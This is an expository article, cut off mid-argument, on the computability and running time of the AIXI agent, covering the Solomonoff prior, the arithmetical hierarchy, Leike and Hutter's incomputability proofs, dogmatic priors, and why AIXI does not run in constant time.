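# The Computability and Running Time of AIXI

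## What AIXI computes, and how computability and running time are measured

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings, learns from what it receives, and acts to maximize the reward it collects. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. It combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, which predicts how a sequence of data will continue, with sequential decision theory, which picks actions by their expected consequences. Theorists use AIXI as a ceiling for intelligent behaviour. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent scores higher than AIXI when agents are scored by the reward they would collect across all computable environments, with simple environments counting for more.

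Defining AIXI does not guarantee that a program can compute it. Such a program would take in everything the agent has seen so far and print the action AIXI would choose. If no such program exists, it is unclear what AIXI's running time would mean. Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, called the model "uncomputable or, at best, approximable". Much of the later theory works out what that phrase means, beginning with a proof that no program computes AIXI.

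Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, explain why one would define an agent before asking about programs. Unlimited computing power would make chess trivial, because a machine could search the whole game tree, but it would not make babysitting a nephew trivial, because nobody has written down what that problem is. AIXI is an attempt to write down the problem for any task that comes with rewards.

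### The cycle of actions and percepts

In each cycle k, the agent takes an action aₖ and the environment returns a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. The history before cycle k is the sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₖ₋₁eₖ₋₁. A policy is a function that assigns an action to every possible history, and AIXI is one such function.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The agent writes its actions on one shared tape, which the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on another, which the agent reads. Each machine also has a private work tape. A percept may depend on the whole history and the current action, but not on future actions. Hutter assumes that the sets of possible actions and percepts are finite and that rewards are bounded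 and never negative.

The horizon h is the number of cycles, including the current one, whose rewards the agent takes into account. In a game of chess that gives a reward only for a win, an agent with a horizon of 1 has no reason to prefer one opening move over another. It needs a horizon long enough to include the end of the game.

In his earlier papers, Hutter writes y for actions and x for percepts, and in the one from 2000 he calls the reward a "credit". Leike and Hutter write a for actions, e for percepts and t for time steps, as do Wyeth and Hutter (2025) in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. This section uses the later a and e but the earlier k for time steps, so that t can stand for a limit on computing time and l for a limit on program length.

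### Prediction: the Solomonoff prior and the universal mixture

If the agent knew the probabilities μ with which its environment produces percepts, it would only have to plan. Hutter notes that a program could do this planning if μ is computable and the actions, percepts and horizon are finite. AIXI does not know μ, so it uses a mixture of a vast class of environments instead, with weights that come from Solomonoff.

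Take a universal Turing machine U, which can run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. A particular program p, with a length of |p| bits, turns up with probability 2^(−|p|). Hence

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output on U begins with x (leaving out programs with surplus bits at the end). A 10-bit program contributes 1/1024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. A million ones in a row have a short program and so a large prior, while a patternless string of the same length needs a program about as long as itself. U is the reference machine: it settles how long each program is, and with that how much each hypothesis counts.

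If a computable probability law μ generates the data, the prior's predictions quickly become accurate. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the squared differences between M's probabilities for the next symbol and the true ones, summed over an infinite run, have a finite expected total. That total is at most about 0.35 times K(μ), up to a constant, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ.

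M is not quite a probability distribution, because some programs print a few symbols and then run for ever without printing any more. Suppose a machine has three programs. The first has weight 1/2 and prints zeros for ever, the second has weight 1/4 and prints ones for ever, and the third has weight 1/4 and prints a single 0 and nothing more. The string 0 then has weight 3/4, but its continuations 00 and 01 have weights 1/2 and 0, so 1/4 is missing. A function that can lose weight in this way as strings grow longer is called a semimeasure. It satisfies ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1), where a true probability distribution would have an equals sign. Wyeth and Hutter interpret the gap as the chance that the interaction ends at some finite time. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probability distributions,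 so the silent programs can't simply be removed in advance.

M covers passive prediction, as of the weather. An agent needs a version that responds to what it does. The universal mixture ξ is that version:

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−|q|),

where the sum runs over all programs q that answer the actions a₁…aₘ with the percepts e₁…eₘ. The double bar marks the actions as given, so ξ attaches probabilities to percepts only. One can also write ξ as a weighted sum of environments, Σ w(ν)·ν, in which an environment ν has the weight w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)). The two forms agree up to a constant factor.

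The mixture contains every lower semicomputable environment, meaning any environment whose probabilities a program can approach from below. This class is somewhat larger than the class of all computable environments, which is how short accounts such as *From AGI to ASI* describe the mixture. It includes environments that may stop producing outputs because, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains, the theory represents environments as machines, and machines can fail to produce an output.

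AIXI needs no extra rule for learning. The Alignment Forum post *intuitive explanation of aixi* describes learning as deletion, in which each new percept removes the programs that would have produced a different percept, and the remaining programs keep their weights.

### Planning: the AIXI formula

The second half of the definition is expectimax, a method of planning that alternates between averaging over percepts and maximising over actions. Let m = k + h − 1 be the last cycle inside the horizon. In cycle k, AIXI takes the action

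aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

The bracket after each operator names the variable it ranges over. The history supplies all actions and percepts before cycle k.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each possible future has a total reward, rₖ + … + rₘ, and a weight from ξ. The sum over eₘ averages over the last percept, and the maximum over aₘ picks the best last action. The same two steps repeat one cycle earlier, and so on back to the present. The order matters because a later action may depend on percepts that arrive before it. The argmax at the front returns the best action itself instead of its value. If two actions tie, either can be chosen.

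Leike and Hutter found a fault in this form of the definition, which goes back to Hutter. It multiplies the whole reward sum by the weight of a future that lasts until cycle m, so if the environment ends earlier, the rewards the agent has already collected don't count. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a tiny reward and the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent following the formula chooses the tiny reward. Their repaired version weights each reward by the probability of the percepts up to the cycle in which the agent receives it. It also replaces the sharp horizon with a discount, so that later rewards count for less and the total stays finite. The two versions agree when the horizon is a single cycle.

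### A choice worked by hand

Suppose the reference machine had only two programs, q₁ and q₂, and the agent had two actions, left and right, with a horizon of 1.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | 2 | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| q₂ | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |

In the first cycle, left scores 1/4 × 0.4 + 1/8 × 0 = 0.1, and right scores 1/4 × 0 + 1/8 × 1 = 0.125. AIXI goes right. The simpler environment is twice as probable, but more is at stake in the other one. (Dividing by the total weight, 3/8, would turn these scores into proper expected rewards of about 0.27 and 0.33 and leave the choice as it was.)

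If q₁ is the true environment, the agent receives a reward of 0. This rules out q₂, which predicted a reward of 1. In the second cycle, left scores 0.1 and right scores 0, and AIXI goes left from then on.

This calculation can stall when it includes the full set of programs. For example, the first cycle might include a third program that is 4 bits long, so its weight is 1/16, and has run for a week without printing anything. If it never prints, right remains the best action. If it is about to print a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right, left's value rises to 0.1625 and left becomes the best action. The choice depends on what the program will eventually do, and running it for another week may not settle that. This doesn't prove that AIXI is incomputable, since there might be a cleverer way to find the action. But it shows the source of the difficulty and why the theory needs finer distinctions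 than "computable" and "not computable".

### Computable, lower semicomputable, limit computable

A function is computable if some program halts on every input with the right answer. For example, a program can test whether any given whole number is prime. If the answer is a real number, such as the square root of 2, the program must compute it to whatever precision the user requests and then halt.

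A function f is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below. This means there is a computable function φ(x, n) whose values never decrease as n grows and whose limit is f(x). Similarly, a birdwatcher's tally of the species in a forest only rises and eventually reaches the true number, but the birdwatcher can't tell when the count is complete.

The standard mathematical example is the halting problem. Let f(p) be 1 if program p eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. We can approximate f(p) by running p, reporting 0 while it runs and switching to 1 if it stops. The reported value never decreases and is eventually correct. But we can't tell from a 0 whether it is final, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can compute f(p) for every p. M(x) can also be approximated from below. As Leike and Hutter describe, we can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−|p|)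 each time another program p finishes printing x. The total rises towards M(x), but we can't tell from it whether it has reached M(x). The mixture ξ is lower semicomputable too.

Some functions can only be approximated from above. The length of the shortest program for a string is an example, because a search may keep finding shorter programs, so the estimate can only fall. A function that can be approximated from both above and below is computable, because a program can run until the two estimates are within ε of each other and then stop. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* stresses that with estimates from only one side, a program can still come arbitrarily close to the value, but no procedure halts with a guaranteed ε-approximation.

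Limit computable functions form the most permissive of these classes. The estimates must still converge to f(x), but they may move both up and down on the way. For example, suppose we want to determine whether exactly one of two programs halts. We can run both and answer "no" at first, "yes" when one stops, and "no" again if the other stops too. The answer changes at most twice, but while either program is still running, we generally can't tell whether it will change again.

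AIXI needs a function in this class just to make a prediction. The probability that y follows x is M(xy)/M(x). The estimates of M(xy) and M(x) only rise, but the estimate of their quotient can move in either direction. Leike and Hutter prove that the quotient is limit computable but not lower semicomputable. They compare the program behind a limit computable function to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment to give a preliminary answer. That answer will be close to the correct one if the program has run for long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

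### The arithmetical hierarchy

Some problems that no program can decide are harder than others. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks them by the quantifiers, "there exists" (∃) and "for all" (∀), needed to define them. In the table, η and θ stand for conditions that a program can check in finite time.

| Class | Form of the definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | ∃k η(n, k) | Program n halts: there is a step k at which it stops |
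| Π1 | ∀k η(n, k) | Program n never halts |
| Δ2 | both ∃i ∀k η(n, i, k) and ∀i ∃k θ(n, i, k) | Exactly one of two programs halts |
| Π2 | ∀i ∃k η(n, i, k) | Program n halts on every input i |
| Δ3 | both ∃i ∀j ∃k η(n, i, j, k) and ∀i ∃j ∀k θ(n, i, j, k) | One program halts on every input and another does not |

The Δ classes contain the problems that have definitions of both forms. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) also describes the levels using oracles, imagined devices that answer questions no program can decide. An ordinary machine with an oracle for the halting problem can decide every problem in Δ2. For Δ3 it needs a stronger oracle that answers the halting problem for machines with the first oracle. Δ2 is also the highest level that a machine without an oracle can approach in the limit.

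Leike and Hutter place a function f in the hierarchy by classifying the set of pairs (x, q), with q a rational number, for which f(x) > q. If this set is in Σ1, f is lower semicomputable, and one can confirm that f(x) > q by computing increasing estimates of f(x) until one exceeds q. If the set is in Δ2, f is limit computable. The hierarchy ranks sets of numbers, so to place a policy such as AIXI in it, one encodes each history as a number and treats the policy as a set of pairs of a history and an action.

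A program prints forever if for every i there is a step k by which it has printed i symbols. This condition has the Π2 form, one level above halting, so removing the silent programs from M makes it harder to approximate. Leike and Hutter prove that, for some reference machines, the version without them is not even limit computable. The theory keeps the semimeasures for this reason.

### Running time and the size of the input

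Computability theory studies whether any program solves a given problem. Running time is a property of a program that halts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the usual definition. The running time of a machine T at size n is the largest number of basic steps T takes to halt with an output on any input of size n. A problem's time complexity is the running time of the most efficient machine that solves it. A problem that no machine solves therefore has no time complexity.

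The size of an input is its length as written, which can differ greatly from its value. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers takes at most about five divisions per decimal digit of the larger number. Trial division, which looks for factors of a number by testing every smaller one, takes about ten times as many steps for each extra digit.

Big-O notation compares such functions while ignoring constant factors. A running time g(n) is O(f(n)) if there are numbers c and n₀ such that g(n) < c·f(n) for every n from n₀ onwards. O(1), or constant time, is the case where f(n) = 1, which means that some fixed number of steps is enough however long the input is. Reading the first entry of a list takes constant time, but finding the largest entry takes longer on longer lists because the program has to look at every entry. A program that always takes 10^100 steps also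 runs in constant time, even though it is far too slow to use.

The notation is informative only if the inputs can grow without limit. If a program halts on each of finitely many inputs, its running time on the slowest one is a constant that bounds its running time on all of them. Complexity theorists therefore treat a problem as an infinite set of instances, and any claim about an agent's running time has to specify which quantities vary from one instance to the next.

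The length of AIXI's history in bits grows in proportion to the number of completed cycles, since by cycle k it contains k − 1 actions and k − 1 percepts. For an agent with roughly human abilities, Hutter suggests 2^16 bits for an action and its percept together, and a current cycle number of around 2^24. The history would then be about 2^40 bits, or 137 gigabytes, long. He remarks that practically no percept would ever recur in such an agent, so a stored table of answers to familiar situations would be of little use.

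Whether the horizon h counts as input depends on how it is set. If h is the same number in every cycle, it is part of the agent's definition. If the agent has a fixed lifetime of m cycles, the horizon in cycle k is m − k + 1, so it shrinks by one each cycle. If a user can set h, or h grows with k by some rule, it varies between instances, and a statement of the running time has to give its effect separately from that of the history.

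The reference machine and the sets of possible actions and percepts are parameters, chosen once. Together with the horizon rule, they determine which function AIXI is. The choice of reference machine can greatly affect behaviour. Leike shows that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior makes the agent misbehave drastically. The machine does not add to the length of the input, because it stays the same while the history grows. Hutter's computable variant, AIXItl, has two more parameters, the program-length limit l and the time limit t, and its computing time per cycle is of the order t·2^l.

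## The case that no program computes AIXI

AIXI has a running time only if some program computes it, and none does. *From AGI to ASI* calls it the "big crux" that neither AIXI nor the intelligence score it maximises is computable. People usually give the reason that AIXI sums over infinitely many programs, but that doesn't prove AIXI is incomputable. Neither does its use of K, the length of the shortest program for an environment, which *Quantum AIXI* (Perrier, 2025) cites along with the sum.

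Programs can compute many infinite sums. Suppose we add up 2^(−i) for every prime number i. The terms after i = 30 total at most 2^(−30), about a billionth, so a program can stop there and know how accurate its answer is. A program could compute a mixture of infinitely many environments in the same way if it could list the environments and compute the probabilities in each. It could give the i-th environment a weight of 2^(−i), add up the first 30 weighted probabilities and be within a billionth of the total.

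The appeal to K has a similar gap. K is incomputable, but a formula that contains an incomputable function can still have a computable result. For example, K(x) − K(x) is always 0. To show that no program computes AIXI, one has to derive a contradiction from the assumption that some program does. Leike and Hutter do this first for prediction and then for action.

### The adversarial sequence

Suppose a program computes the Solomonoff prior M. Then another program can use it to write an infinite sequence of bits z₁z₂z₃… that always goes against M's predictions. Given the bits so far, the second program computes M's probability that the next bit is a 1. If this is more than 1/2, it writes a 0, and otherwise it writes a 1. Leike and Hutter call the result the M-adversarial sequence.

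M can't be large on this sequence. The probabilities of the two possible next bits add up to at most 1, so the bit that the program writes always has a probability of at most 1/2. Multiplying n of these probabilities gives

M(z₁…zₙ) ≤ 2^(−n).

But M can't be very small on it either. Some program prints this sequence, so that program is in the sum that defines M. It adds at least a fixed weight w to the prior of the first n bits, however large n is:

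M(z₁…zₙ) ≥ w.

The upper bound falls towards 0 while the lower bound stays constant, so for some n they contradict each other. Therefore no program computes M.

Suppose the program that prints the sequence is 20 bits long, so that w = 2^(−20), or 1/1,048,576.

| Bits written | M is at most | M is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/1,048,576 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,048,576 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 1/1,048,576 |
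| 21 | 1/2,097,152 | 1/1,048,576 |

Both bounds can still hold after 20 bits if M is exactly 2^(−20), but they can't both hold after 21. A real program of this kind would be much longer because it would have to contain the program for M, but a length of 10,000 bits would only move the contradiction to bit 10,001.

A program that computes M to any requested precision may never determine whether a probability is exactly 1/2. It can instead write any bit whose probability it has confirmed to be below 0.51. Since 0.51^21 is less than 2^(−20), the contradiction still occurs at bit 21.

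If M is not computable, the contradiction disappears. The sequence still exists, but no program prints it, so M need not stay above a fixed weight. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, use the same argument to show that M is also incomputable when the probabilities of the next symbol are rescaled to add up to 1.

The idea predates AIXI. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, traces it to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short general argument that no computable predictor converges to the right predictions on every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor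 gives probability at most 1/2, so the predictor never learns the sequence. M is therefore incomputable because it succeeds on every computable sequence, and any other method that did so would also be incomputable, even if its definition contained no infinite sum.

A similar construction shows that no program can approximate M's predictions from below, using estimates that only rise towards the true values. Suppose one could. We could then search through runs of 1s of every length until we found one after which the estimated probability of another 1 exceeded 1/2, and write a 0 after it. The search would succeed because M's probability of another 1 approaches 1 as the run grows. Repeating the search after each 0 gives a computable sequence on which M gives the wrong bit the higher probability infinitely often, which contradicts Solomonoff's convergence theorem. Sterkenburg adds that the original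 argument still applies if predictors can use an oracle for the halting problem but must succeed on every sequence that a machine with the oracle can compute.

### Where the halting problem enters

If a program could list all computable probability laws and compute each of them, their mixture would be computable, as in the example with weights 2^(−i). That mixture would also learn every computable sequence, which no computable predictor can do. So no program can list and compute all of these laws.

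Sterkenburg explains the obstacle with functions on whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … that give an answer for every input. Then g(i) = fᵢ(i) + 1 would also be such a function, but it would differ from each fᵢ at input i, so the list would be incomplete.

We can list all programs if we include those that run forever on some inputs. The argument about g no longer works, because fᵢ(i) may have no value, and then neither does g(i). Solomonoff's approach, which Leonid Levin later made rigorous, uses such a list, so the mixture includes programs that stop producing output.

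With the complete list, the obstacle to computing M(x) is the individual terms of the sum, not its infinite length. To find out how much a program adds to M(x), we may have to know whether it will ever print x, and in general, deciding this is as hard as deciding whether a program halts.

### Why AIXI needs its own proof

The incomputability of the mixture ξ does not by itself prove that AIXI's policy is incomputable. The agent only needs to pick the action with the highest value, which can be easy even if the values themselves are incomputable.

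Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct an extreme example for an agent with two actions and a fixed lifetime of m cycles. Their reference machine treats the first m bits of every program as a key. If bit i of the key is 1, the machine swaps the agent's two actions in cycle i before passing the action to the environment. All keys have the same weight, so every sequence of actions leads to the same mixture of percepts. The mixture is still incomputable, but every policy is optimal, including always taking the same action.

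### The adversarial environment

The proof for AIXI uses the repaired definition with discounted rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its expected future reward, scaled so that a reward of 1 in every remaining cycle gives a value of 1. In every cycle, the agent gives some weight to later rewards.

Suppose a program computes AIXI's policy π. Leike and Hutter use it to build an environment μ. In each cycle, μ runs the program on the history so far and compares the result with the agent's action. The reward is 0 as long as they match. Once the agent deviates from π, it receives a reward of 1 in that cycle and every later one, whatever it does. Since π is computable by assumption, μ is computable too. It therefore belongs to AIXI's mixture and has positive prior weight w(μ).

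Now let AIXI act in μ. Its policy is π, so it receives a reward of 0 in every cycle and its true value is 0. Hutter proved that as an agent follows a policy in an environment from the mixture, the value of that policy according to ξ converges to its true value with probability 1 (on-policy value convergence). Since μ is deterministic, this convergence holds on the one history that AIXI produces there. The value AIXI expects thus converges to 0, and in some cycle k it is below w(μ).

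Consider what would happen if the agent deviated in cycle k. In μ, it would receive 1 from then on, so the value of deviating there is 1. After the history so far, the weight of μ in the mixture is

w(μ) × μ(e₁…eₖ₋₁ ‖ a₁…aₖ₋₁) / ξ(e₁…eₖ₋₁ ‖ a₁…aₖ₋₁).

The numerator of the fraction is 1, because μ predicted every percept with certainty, and the denominator is at most 1. So μ still has a weight of at least w(μ). Deviating has a value of 1 in μ, and its value in the other environments can't be negative, since no reward is negative. The expected value of deviating is therefore at least w(μ).

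Let h be the history before cycle k, V*(h) the best value available according to ξ, and V′(h) the value of deviating. Putting the steps together gives

w(μ) > V*(h) ≥ V′(h) ≥ w(μ),

which is impossible. So no program computes AIXI's policy.

For example, if w(μ) is 2^(−20), AIXI will at some point expect less than a millionth of the maximum reward from continuing as before. But deviating still has about a one-in-a-million chance of leading to the maximum reward forever, so AIXI should deviate. Unlike the argument about M, this one doesn't show when the contradiction arises, because the convergence theorem doesn't bound how long convergence takes.

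AIXI need not learn that deviating would earn more reward. The convergence theorem concerns only the value of the policy the agent follows, and AIXI may remain badly wrong about actions it never tries. The proof requires only that AIXI's experience never rules out μ.

The construction also shows how AIXI differs from any given program. For any computable policy, there is an environment that gives a reward of 0 until the agent deviates from the policy, and 1 in every cycle afterward. An agent that follows the policy never receives any reward there. AIXI may act the same way for a long time, but it must eventually deviate and start receiving the reward.

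One can still define an environment that gives zero reward for as long as the agent acts like AIXI, so that AIXI never earns any. This is consistent with the theory because the environment is not lower semicomputable and so has no weight in the mixture. Meulemans and colleagues note that an environment containing other AIXI agents also lies outside the class that AIXI considers, so AIXI's predictions there need not converge to the truth.

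### What the theorem covers

The proof works for every reference machine, because it only requires that w(μ) > 0. It also works however AIXI chooses between equally good actions, because one can build an adversarial environment for any computable policy that is assumed to be optimal. Leike and Hutter note that a similar proof works for Hutter's original definition of value.

Leike and Hutter first published the theorem in 2015. *On the Computability of AIXI* proves it both for discounted rewards and for a finite lifetime, with the lifetime treated as an input because the policy for any single lifetime is a finite table and therefore computable.

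The theorem shows that no single program gives AIXI's action after every history, but each individual action is still computable. After a given history, AIXI takes one of finitely many actions, and for each one there is a trivial program that prints it. One of these programs gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which.

Despite the theorem, computable agents can score almost as well as AIXI. *Bad Universal Priors* explains that a program could store AIXI's actions for the first k cycles and then do anything. If k is large enough, discounting makes the remaining rewards almost worthless. Staying close to the best value after every history is harder, and Leike and Hutter prove that, for one specially built reference machine, no program can do this.

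### Reference machines that make AIXI imitate a program

Although no reference machine makes AIXI computable, some make it behave like a chosen program most of the time. The exact result in *Bad Universal Priors* is as follows. Take any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any ε > 0. Then there is another universal mixture ξ′ such that π(h) is the only optimal action for AIXI with ξ′ after every history h that meets two conditions:

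- All the agent's actions in h are the ones π would have taken.
- The value of continuing with π after h, according to ξ, is greater than ε.

The construction resembles the adversarial environment with the rewards reversed. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but pays 0 for ever once the agent deviates. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

As long as the agent follows π, both ν and ξ give every percept the same probability, so experience doesn't change their shares of the total weight, which remain 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.

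With ε = 0.1, these shares are about 0.909 and 0.091. Following π has the same value in both parts of the mixture, and by the second condition that value is more than 0.1. Deviating has value 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most 0.091. AIXI therefore keeps following π and never finds out that deviating is safe.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In their example, the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and a policy gets only every third bit right. The policy's average reward of 1/3 can be enough to keep AIXI following it, even though guessing at random would get half the bits right. With a horizon of 1, however, the threat of losing future rewards has no effect, and AIXI learns to predict the bits.

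For every computable policy π and every ε > 0, some universal mixture makes AIXI imitate π so closely that AIXI's value at the start is within ε of π's in every environment, even incomputable ones. To prove this, Leike and Hutter choose a cycle after which the remaining rewards are worth less than ε, and a prior dogmatic enough to make AIXI follow π until then. For example, π can be the policy of doing nothing. If the lifetime is finite, they can make AIXI follow any policy for all of it.

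This doesn't conflict with the theorem that AIXI is incomputable. Suppose we choose a prior that makes AIXI imitate π and then put AIXI in the adversarial environment for π. The rewards are 0 for as long as AIXI follows π, so the value of continuing with π converges to 0 and eventually falls below ε. The second condition then fails, so AIXI can deviate from π, and the incomputability proof shows that it eventually does. Because it may deviate very late, its score at the start can still be within ε of π's.

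Leike and Hutter consider these reference machines unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to require that programs for an ordinary machine need only a few extra bits to run on the new one. The dogmatic machine does well by this standard, since programs need at most 10 extra bits when ε = 1/1000. One could also require a short translation in the other direction, whose length depends on how complicated π is. But Leike and Hutter point out that these requirements involve first choosing an ordinary machine to compare with.

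## The claim that AIXI runs in constant time

AIXI's definition includes no penalty for computation, and *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes the ideal policy as one that maximises expected reward without taking the agent's own computation into account. In the model with two Turing machines, the environment waits until the agent has written its action, so a cycle lasts as long as the agent needs. If we measure time in cycles, AIXI takes the same time to act in cycle 10 as in cycle 10 million, which makes it easy to claim that AIXI runs in constant time.

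The claim is false, but it resembles several true statements. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, its whole policy fits in a finite table. AIXItl, the computable variant, takes about as long in a late cycle as in an early one. An oracle could answer in one step the questions that make AIXI incomputable. Every real computer is finite, which limits how long any halting program can run on it.

### A table for a fixed lifetime

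Suppose an agent lives for exactly m cycles and has finitely many possible actions and percepts. Then there are finitely many histories, and we can imagine a list that gives AIXI's action for each one. A program that contains this list only has to look up the action for the current history.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses a table of this kind to argue that computability theory can't rule out a machine that passes the Turing Test. He assumes that two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one is satisfied that the other is conscious. A finite table could then list every possible conversation, along with what a given person would say next. The table would be far too large for the observed universe, but the function it represents is computable because the table is finite.

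For a small agent, the table is modest. Take two actions, four percepts and a lifetime of 10 cycles. We don't need separate rows for different past actions, because, as Hutter notes, an agent that always follows the same policy could work out its past actions from its percepts. This leaves 4^(k−1) cases in cycle k, and the table has

1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4^9 = (4^10 − 1)/3 = 349,525

entries. With one bit per action, it takes up about 44 kilobytes. A program can store it as a tree with four branches at each node and follow one branch per percept, so it reaches its answer after at most nine branches. (A table that also covered histories in which the agent had acted differently from AIXI would have 8^(k−1) rows for cycle k, or 153,391,689 in all.)

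The smaller table can be filled in 2^349,525 ways, and one of them matches AIXI, given a rule for breaking ties. The program that uses this table exists even if nobody knows which table it is. AIXI's policy for any single lifetime is therefore computable, as Leike and Hutter acknowledge.

But the same argument works for any problem with finitely many inputs. Chess on an ordinary board has finitely many positions, so a table of best moves would play it perfectly in constant time. There are 2^1000 − 1 programs shorter than 1,000 bits, and a table with one bit for each could record which of them halt. A program containing that table would solve the halting problem for all of them in constant time. These constant bounds follow from restricting the inputs to a finite set, so they don't make chess easy or contradict Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem for all programs.

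Complexity theorists avoid this by letting the problem grow. Aaronson points out that a board game has to be generalised to an n × n board before one can discuss its complexity. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that, for chess generalised this way, deciding which player wins from a given position is as hard as any problem that a program can solve in exponential time. For AIXI, the natural quantity to vary is the lifetime m, so Leike and Hutter treat it as an input.

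The table has a constant size only if m is fixed. It has about 367 billion entries at a lifetime of 20 cycles and more than 10^122 at a little over 200 cycles. Aaronson quotes an upper limit from cosmology of roughly 10^122 bits for any observable process.

### One program for every lifetime

The size of the tables is the smaller problem. A table exists for each lifetime, but no program produces them all. The difference lies in the order of two quantifiers:

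- For every m, there is a program that gives AIXI's actions for lifetime m.
- There is a program that, for every m, gives AIXI's actions for lifetime m.

The first statement is true because of the tables, but the second is false because the theorem that no program computes AIXI also applies to it. The halting problem has the same structure. For every n, there is a table that records which programs shorter than n bits halt, but a program that produced the correct table for every n would solve the halting problem.

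If the environment is known and computable, a program could fill in the table by planning ahead. With the mixture ξ, filling in an entry requires comparing scores that depend on what every program in the mixture will eventually print.

Computer scientists say that a program runs in constant time when it looks up answers in a table, but they also state how long the table takes to build. Grandjean and Jachiet (2025) note in *Constant Time with Minimal Preprocessing, a Robust and Extensive Complexity Class* that reading an input of size N takes time N, so linear time is the accepted minimum for a problem that turns an input into an output. A program can answer in constant time when it has already prepared some tables and then receives a short question.

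Given a number N, a program can spend time proportional to N building tables, and then perform certain operations in constant time on a few numbers, each smaller than some fixed power of N. In the simplest example, the program lists the square roots of all numbers up to N, rounded down, and then looks up whichever one the user wants. Addition, multiplication, division and logarithms can also be computed this way.

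The time allowed for preprocessing affects which operations qualify as constant-time. Grandjean and Jachiet prove that if this time grows more slowly than every positive power of N, even multiplication no longer qualifies. If it may grow faster than every polynomial, additional operations qualify. A claim of "constant time after preprocessing" is therefore incomplete unless it states how much preprocessing is allowed. No preprocessing time can be stated for AIXI's tables, because no program builds them from m.

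One might still object that a real agent has only one lifetime, so the other tables don't matter. Aaronson faces a similar objection, since he limits conversations to 10^20 bits even though his subject is how resource requirements grow. He replies that the Turing Test is defined in terms of human beings, whose capacity for conversation is finite, so it's unclear whether the test makes sense for arbitrarily long conversations. He says this doubt doesn't arise for mathematical problems such as factoring and halting.

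AIXI belongs with the mathematical problems. Its formula specifies an action for every history and every lifetime m, without fixing a value of m. Some versions have no finite lifetime. *From AGI to ASI* lists "a time horizon or discounting scheme" among the things one has to specify, and an agent that discounts later rewards can run forever. It may encounter infinitely many histories, so no finite table contains its policy.

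### An agent with capped programs

The claim of constant time fits AIXItl better than AIXI, because AIXItl's computing time per cycle is of the order t·2^l, which doesn't depend on the cycle number k. For example, with l = 20 and t = 1,000,000, every cycle takes about 10^12 steps.

Hutter lets the programs inside AIXItl work incrementally, by keeping notes on their work tapes and reusing them in later cycles. The agent can therefore use a growing history without spending more and more time on each cycle, just as a shopkeeper who keeps a running total can add the day's takings as quickly in the tenth year as in the first. The total computation time still grows in proportion to the number of cycles.

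However, t·2^l is constant only because someone has chosen t and l, and it doubles with each bit added to l. AIXI itself has no such limits, and no choice of t and l gives its running time. Hutter notes that a mixture restricted to environments within both limits becomes the full mixture ξ as t and l go to infinity. As they do, t·2^l also grows without bound.

AIXItl is also a different agent from AIXI for every choice of t and l, because it follows a computable policy. At least in the version with discounted rewards, AIXI eventually deviates from any computable policy in the adversarial environment built for that policy, so there is a history after which the two agents act differently.

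### Free answers from an oracle

Suppose we give a machine an oracle for the halting problem and count each question to it as one step. This removes the obstacle to computing ξ, because the machine can now find out whether a program will ever print a given percept.

It might then work through AIXI's formula directly. With two actions and four percepts, each cycle of planning multiplies the number of possible futures by eight, so there are 32,768 at a horizon of 5 and 1,073,741,824 at a horizon of 10. Even if a machine could look up the weight of each future in one step, visiting all of them would take time exponential in the horizon.

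A better-designed machine could use the oracle to avoid going through the planning tree itself. Suppose a program computes increasingly accurate estimates of the score for going left, always from below, and stops if an estimate exceeds some number q. The program goes through the whole tree for each estimate, but the machine never has to run it. The machine only queries the oracle on whether the program would stop, which happens exactly when the score is above q.

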